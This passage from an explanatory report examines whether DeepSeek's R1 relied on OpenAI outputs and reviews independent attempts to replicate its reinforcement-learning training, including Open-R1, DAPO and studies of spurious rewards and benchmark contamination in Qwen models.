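DeepSeek also tested whether a model that had never seen o1's reasoning could learn to reason through RL. If so, R1 would not have needed to copy o1 either. The company took Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1. It trained the model for about 10,000 RL steps and called the result Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero.

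| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | Not reported |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct (Alibaba's fine-tuned version) | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero (DeepSeek's RL version) | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The 2025 problems did not exist when Alibaba trained the base model. The RL-trained model still did about four times as well on them as Alibaba's version, so it had not simply memorized old answers. The experiment is good evidence that RL can substantially improve performance in mathematics without any traces from o1.

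The Qwen2-Math result is much weaker evidence about R1. The final score on the 2024 exam was equivalent to solving six or seven of the 30 problems, whereas R1-Zero solved 77.9%. DeepSeek also compared its model with Alibaba's instruct version and gave no score for the base model it started from, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference RL produced. Qwen2-Math's release date rules out only training on o1's outputs. ChatGPT had been public since late 2022, so the web text used to train Qwen2-Math could have contained many answers from earlier OpenAI models, as V3-Base's did.

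Alibaba's Qwen2-Math, which had extra training on mathematics, improved with RL, while DeepSeek's early RL runs on another 7-billion-parameter model had failed. This suggests that the results of RL depend heavily on the base model's earlier training data, but an experiment on Qwen2-Math cannot show what data V3-Base was trained on.

### Hidden traces, a mistaken identity and writing style

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces from users and showed only a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek therefore could not have obtained the full traces just by asking o1 questions and saving the replies. This makes wholesale copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek had extracted reasoning outputs, and a developer can also train on summaries and final answers.

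GPT-4o had no hidden reasoning traces, but its outputs would have been poor training data for long reasoning. On DeepSeek's set of 2024 competition problems, it solved 24.7% and averaged 711 tokens per answer, while R1 solved 61.8% and averaged 8,793 tokens on reasoning alone. GPT-4o's answers could have supplied facts, style or short solutions, but not many of the long traces R1 is known for, in which a model rechecks and corrects its work.

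Another common argument that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs is that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which users noticed soon after its release in December 2024. V3 could have learned this from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's replies, but V3-Base could also have learned it from the huge number of ChatGPT conversations posted online. Google's Gemini once said in Chinese that it was a chatbot made by Baidu, and few people took that as proof that Google had distilled Baidu's model. The mistake does suggest that DeepSeek had not cleaned its data very thoroughly.

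Studies of writing style have the same weakness. Researchers at Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in March 2025 that their classifiers attributed about 74% of R1's texts to OpenAI. They had trained the classifiers only on text from OpenAI's models, Claude, Gemini and Llama, so the result shows that R1's prose resembled OpenAI's more than that of the other three. It doesn't show whether the resemblance came from deliberate distillation, web text or that unnamed rewriting model. Style is also a poor guide to where a model learned mathematics.

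The specialists whom Scientific American quoted after the peer review leaned towards DeepSeek's account. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found its rebuttal as convincing as one could expect from any publication. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but said that other groups' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that its method worked well enough without them. Both were judging plausibility, since neither they nor the public had the training data. Even if DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's traces, it may still have used them.

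### Breach of terms, illegality and hypocrisy

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. If DeepSeek's staff, or people working for them, took outputs through OpenAI accounts and trained on them, they broke that contract. Gathering ChatGPT answers that other people had posted on the web is different, because DeepSeek had no agreement with OpenAI about those pages. This is the only claim DeepSeek admits, and it gives OpenAI the weakest grounds for complaint.

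Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily illegal. The House Select Committee on China used the word "unlawfully" in its announcement but did not name a law. Anthropic complained of violations of its terms and regional restrictions. The NSA, CISA and FBI described "malicious" activity but also referred to terms of use. OpenAI has little recourse under copyright, because its terms assign rights in the output to the user and US law does not protect text without a human author. Opening accounts under false pretences could raise other legal questions, but a court would need facts that nobody has published.

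The Chinese government rejects the distillation allegations. Its foreign ministry called on the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). According to the state newspaper Global Times, the commerce ministry said that the accusations had no legal basis, that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and that the US was applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

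Many critics outside China have also called the complaint hypocritical, because American companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic, one of the accusers, is open to the same criticism. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books in bulk from pirate libraries. The settlement came to about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026).

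Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors taking a model's abilities without permission, and warns that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as weapons development. The hypocrisy charge doesn't address the concern about safeguards, but it weakens Anthropic's objection about permission, since the authors had not given permission either. None of this shows whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek has at least been consistent in releasing R1 on terms that allow anyone to train other models on its outputs.

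## What did independent replications reproduce, and what was missing from the report?

Outside groups have roughly confirmed the scores of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and shown that RL like DeepSeek's can improve smaller models. Nobody appears to have published a replication of R1's own training.

"Replicating R1" can mean rerunning benchmarks on the released models, training smaller models on R1's outputs, or repeating the RL on a base model. Only the last tests the report's main claim, that a base model can learn to reason from rewards alone, without example traces.

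### Open-R1 and the distilled models

Hugging Face began the best-known attempt about a week after R1's release. Hugging Face's *Open R1* has a three-step plan:

1. Reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models by fine-tuning on traces from R1.
2. Reproduce the RL that made R1-Zero, which would probably require large new datasets in mathematics, reasoning and code.
3. Take a base model through a multi-stage sequence like R1's.

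The team first checked DeepSeek's published scores. Its first progress report, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* post of February 2025, covered the six distilled models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. All six came within about three points of DeepSeek's figures. The team later repeated the test and added others, including the AIME:

| Distilled model | MATH-500, DeepSeek | MATH-500, Hugging Face | AIME 2024, DeepSeek | AIME 2024, Hugging Face |
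|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 83.9% | 83.1% | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 92.8% | 94.5% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 93.9% | 94.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 95.6% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 8B | 89.1% | 88.6% | 50.4% | 43.9% |
| Llama 70B | 94.5% | 95.1% | 70.0% | 63.0% |

The MATH-500 scores match closely, but five of the six AIME scores are three to seven points below DeepSeek's. (One of these gaps doesn't show in Hugging Face's own table, which gives DeepSeek's score for Llama 8B as 41.7%. The 50.4% here comes from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.) Hugging Face thought the differences probably came from the number of answers sampled per problem, which DeepSeek had given only as a range. That probably doesn't explain the AIME results, since the supplement later gave DeepSeek's number as 64, the same as Hugging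 Face's. The gaps are small because the AIME has 30 problems, so seven points is about two of them.

Hugging Face had to generate its own data for the distillation step because DeepSeek had not published its 800,000 samples. It ran R1 on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. The team released 220,000 mathematics traces in February 2025, 100,000 solutions to programming problems in March, and a mixed set of 350,000 checked traces in May. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the mixed set scored 52.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's distilled model in the same comparison. Hugging Face's model did worse on MATH-500 (89.0% against 93.5%) and slightly better on science and programming.

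Hugging Face declared step one complete on 26 May 2025. A year later it had not announced completing either of the other two. The results of its distilled model confirm that R1's traces are good training material and that less than half as many samples can be enough. But any strong reasoning model could supply such traces, so these results are not evidence of how R1 learned to reason.

### How small a model can learn this way?

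Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the RL idea within days of R1's release, in a project called TinyZero. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 7 and 25 can reach 53 with 4 × 7 + 25. A program can check any answer, so the game suits the kind of reward DeepSeek used. The developers reported that a model with 0.5 billion parameters failed to learn to reason, while one with 3 billion learned to propose a combination, check it and try another. According to Hugging Face, the 3-billion-parameter experiment cost less than $30.

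DeepSeek's early runs on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed on the much harder AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. In the supplement, DeepSeek advises researchers who want to test RL from scratch to use large models. TinyZero doesn't contradict this advice, because a small model can find a correct Countdown answer by chance often enough to earn rewards, which is much less likely on an AIME problem.

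Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger counterexample in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematics in its pretraining, for 27 hours on eight A100 chips. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from five problems to 13. RL barely improved a general Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but it helped much more after they had pretrained the model further on mathematical text.

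Both a base model's size and what it has already learned therefore matter, as DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B also suggested. DeepSeek did not name the 7-billion-parameter model that failed, so outsiders cannot tell how much mathematics it had been trained on.

### Matching DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run

The clearest target for replication was DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, because anyone can download the same base model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, tried to match it. They worked at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and at universities including Tsinghua. Plain GRPO got them only 30%, so they added a series of changes:

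| Training method, with changes added in turn | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cuts off | 36% |
| Let improbable tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalize answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41% |
| Give every token the same weight | 42% |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The first change was needed because plain GRPO marked cut-off answers as failures even when the reasoning was sound. For the second, Yu and colleagues loosened GRPO's clipping by raising the upper margin from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. With the usual margin, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 has no effective cap. Training therefore kept reinforcing what the model already tended to write, until its answers to some questions were nearly identical and it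 stopped exploring. The last change, which brought the largest gain, removed groups of answers with identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal.

Yu and colleagues reached 50% in half the training steps DeepSeek used, and released their code and data. Their result independently confirmed that RL alone can bring this base model to about DeepSeek's score. They also found that DeepSeek's published recipe was not enough to reach that score, and said the preprint may have omitted critical details.

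DeepSeek published its settings for the run six months later, and many matched those in the ByteDance experiments. Both teams sampled 16 answers per question, collected 8,192 answers at a time and used each batch for 16 updates. But DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, against ByteDance's 20,480, and trained on programming and science problems as well as mathematics. A higher limit cuts off fewer answers, which may explain part of the gap between 30% and 47%. The rest of the gap is hard to explain without DeepSeek's training code and problems.

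### Do longer traces mean better reasoning?

DeepSeek presented the growing length of R1-Zero's reasoning traces as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues argued that GRPO itself may have caused some of the growth. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token answer gets a push of −0.01, while each token in a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, it favours short ones.

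Liu and colleagues removed the division by answer length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation of rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. In their experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers became much shorter and the model stayed about as accurate. Answers still lengthened as the model improved, so the length bias was not the only cause of longer answers.

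Other researchers consider the bias minor. *DAPO*'s equal weighting of tokens, which addresses the same problem, added only one point, though it made training more stable. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each GRPO step, so the effect on training is "not very significant". It is also unclear whether R1-Zero's training had the bias. Liu and colleagues took the division by length from DeepSeek's 2024 paper on GRPO, but the formula in the R1 supplement does not include it. The training code would show which version DeepSeek used.

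Liu and colleagues also tested whether RL had created R1-Zero's habit of stopping to reconsider. They ran V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions and found that it wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any RL. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers with such phrases were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek's own count is compatible with this, because reflective words became five to seven times as frequent during training and so were present at the start. RL seems to have amplified a habit that V3-Base had picked up in pretraining. Yu and colleagues reported almost no checking or backtracking early in their own run, but they supported this with individual examples, not a count.

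### The Qwen problem

The main weakness in this evidence is that many of these replications, including the two most impressive, started from Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding answers that matched incorrect labels raised it by 24.6 points. Random or incorrect rewards often produced no gain in two other open model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2. A higher score on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned from its correct answers.

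Shao and colleagues propose that clipping favours whatever a model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason by writing code, which often helps it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had seen the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It could complete six of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, but none from the 2025 exam, which took place after the model's release. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination from the dataset behind MATH-500.

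Part of the gain may also come from the prompt format. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given only the question, and none of it with the template used to train R1-Zero. RL that starts from an unsuitable template can produce a huge improvement just by restoring what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose that the trained model should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

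Wu and colleagues then repeated the RL experiment on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and inverted rewards made the model worse. These results are good evidence for the principle behind R1-Zero, though solving long arithmetic problems is a much narrower skill than competition mathematics.

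Memorization may not be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the results of random-reward training on OLMo 2 depended on how far pretraining had gone and on whether the prompt contained a mathematical instruction. It proposes that the prompt draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes the cause as unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and models. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

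The objection applies less to R1 than to the replications, because DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model and R1 scored 75% on the 2025 AIME. Yu and colleagues' result is more open to it because they reported only the 2024 exam. Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but they found that the general 7-billion-parameter version could complete four of that exam's problems. Still, the 32-billion-parameter model scored close to zero before RL, so it could not recite the answers then. The comparison between plain GRPO and the improved method is also fair, since both started from the same model.

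### Has anyone repeated the training at full scale?

No group appears to have published a replication of R1-Zero's or R1's training on V3-Base. The ByteDance run used a model with about a twentieth as many parameters as V3-Base. MiniMax's M1 is closer in scale, but MiniMax started from its own base model, so its success supports the general approach but does not check DeepSeek's results.

Computing cost is probably not the main obstacle to replicating R1-Zero, since DeepSeek put that run at about $202,000. A replicator would also need tens of thousands of problems with reliable answers, and software that can train a 671-billion-parameter model and generate very long answers with it. DeepSeek described its RL software in the supplement but did not release it. It did publish the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the distilled models, code for running them and a sample of the data.

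| Part of the process | What DeepSeek has published | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of V3-Base | Weights, design, number of tokens | The text and a list of its sources |
| RL on reasoning problems | Formula, reward rules, number of problems by subject, settings for the 32-billion-parameter run | The problems, the tests for programming answers, the training code |
| Cold-start data | The method, DeepSeek-V3's role in refining the traces, some of the prompts | The traces, and whether the "LLM" that rewrote some of them in a conversational style was also DeepSeek-V3 |
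| Large-scale SFT | Sample counts, average lengths, settings, a few examples | The 804,745 samples |
| RL on general requests | How the reward models work, the instructions for judging answers | The reward models and the ranked answers used to train them |

Replicators had to rebuild much of what the report left out. Yu and colleagues collected 17,000 mathematics problems from the web and competition sites, and used a language model to rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number. For a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version described the answer as k − m√n and asked for k + m + n, which is 19. The rewriting made automatic checking more reliable, but it also made their training data differ from DeepSeek's in ways that nobody outside DeepSeek can measure.

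### How transparent was DeepSeek by comparison?

Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek five of the 20 points for data in its December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards a point for each item a company discloses adequately. DeepSeek earned points for disclosing the size of its data, the general methods and purposes of its filtering, and the sources and purpose of its synthetic data. It earned none for naming its main public or licensed sources, describing its web crawler, or documenting the data well enough for others to replicate it.

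DeepSeek earned four of nine points on computing. Three of the five it lost were for energy, carbon emissions and water. A fourth was for the total number of operations in the final training run. That seems strict, because readers can make a reasonable estimate from DeepSeek's GPU-hours. The low mark for data matters more to anyone who wants to repeat the training.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critical review in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence, reaches a similar conclusion. It compares the undisclosed data to a chemistry experiment with unnamed reagents. It objects that the supplement gives the number of problems but not where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them or whether copyright covers them. This criticism is correct for most of the data but slightly too sweeping, because DeepSeek does name two sources of programming problems, the competition site Codeforces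 (5,151 problems) and AtCoder (2,504). The review recommends mandatory, structured documentation of training data and independent audits.

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1 than DeepSeek did about R1. It said it had trained the model with large-scale RL and that o1 did better when it had more time to think, but it did not publish the algorithm, the reward rules, the model's size or the weights. Yu and colleagues complained that both companies had concealed key details, but they could at least try DeepSeek's method and measure how far short it fell. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said after R1's release that DeepSeek had found some of the same ideas that OpenAI used for o1. Outsiders can't check that comparison. Nor can they examine the model underneath o1 for signs of reasoning before RL, as Liu and colleagues did with V3-Base.
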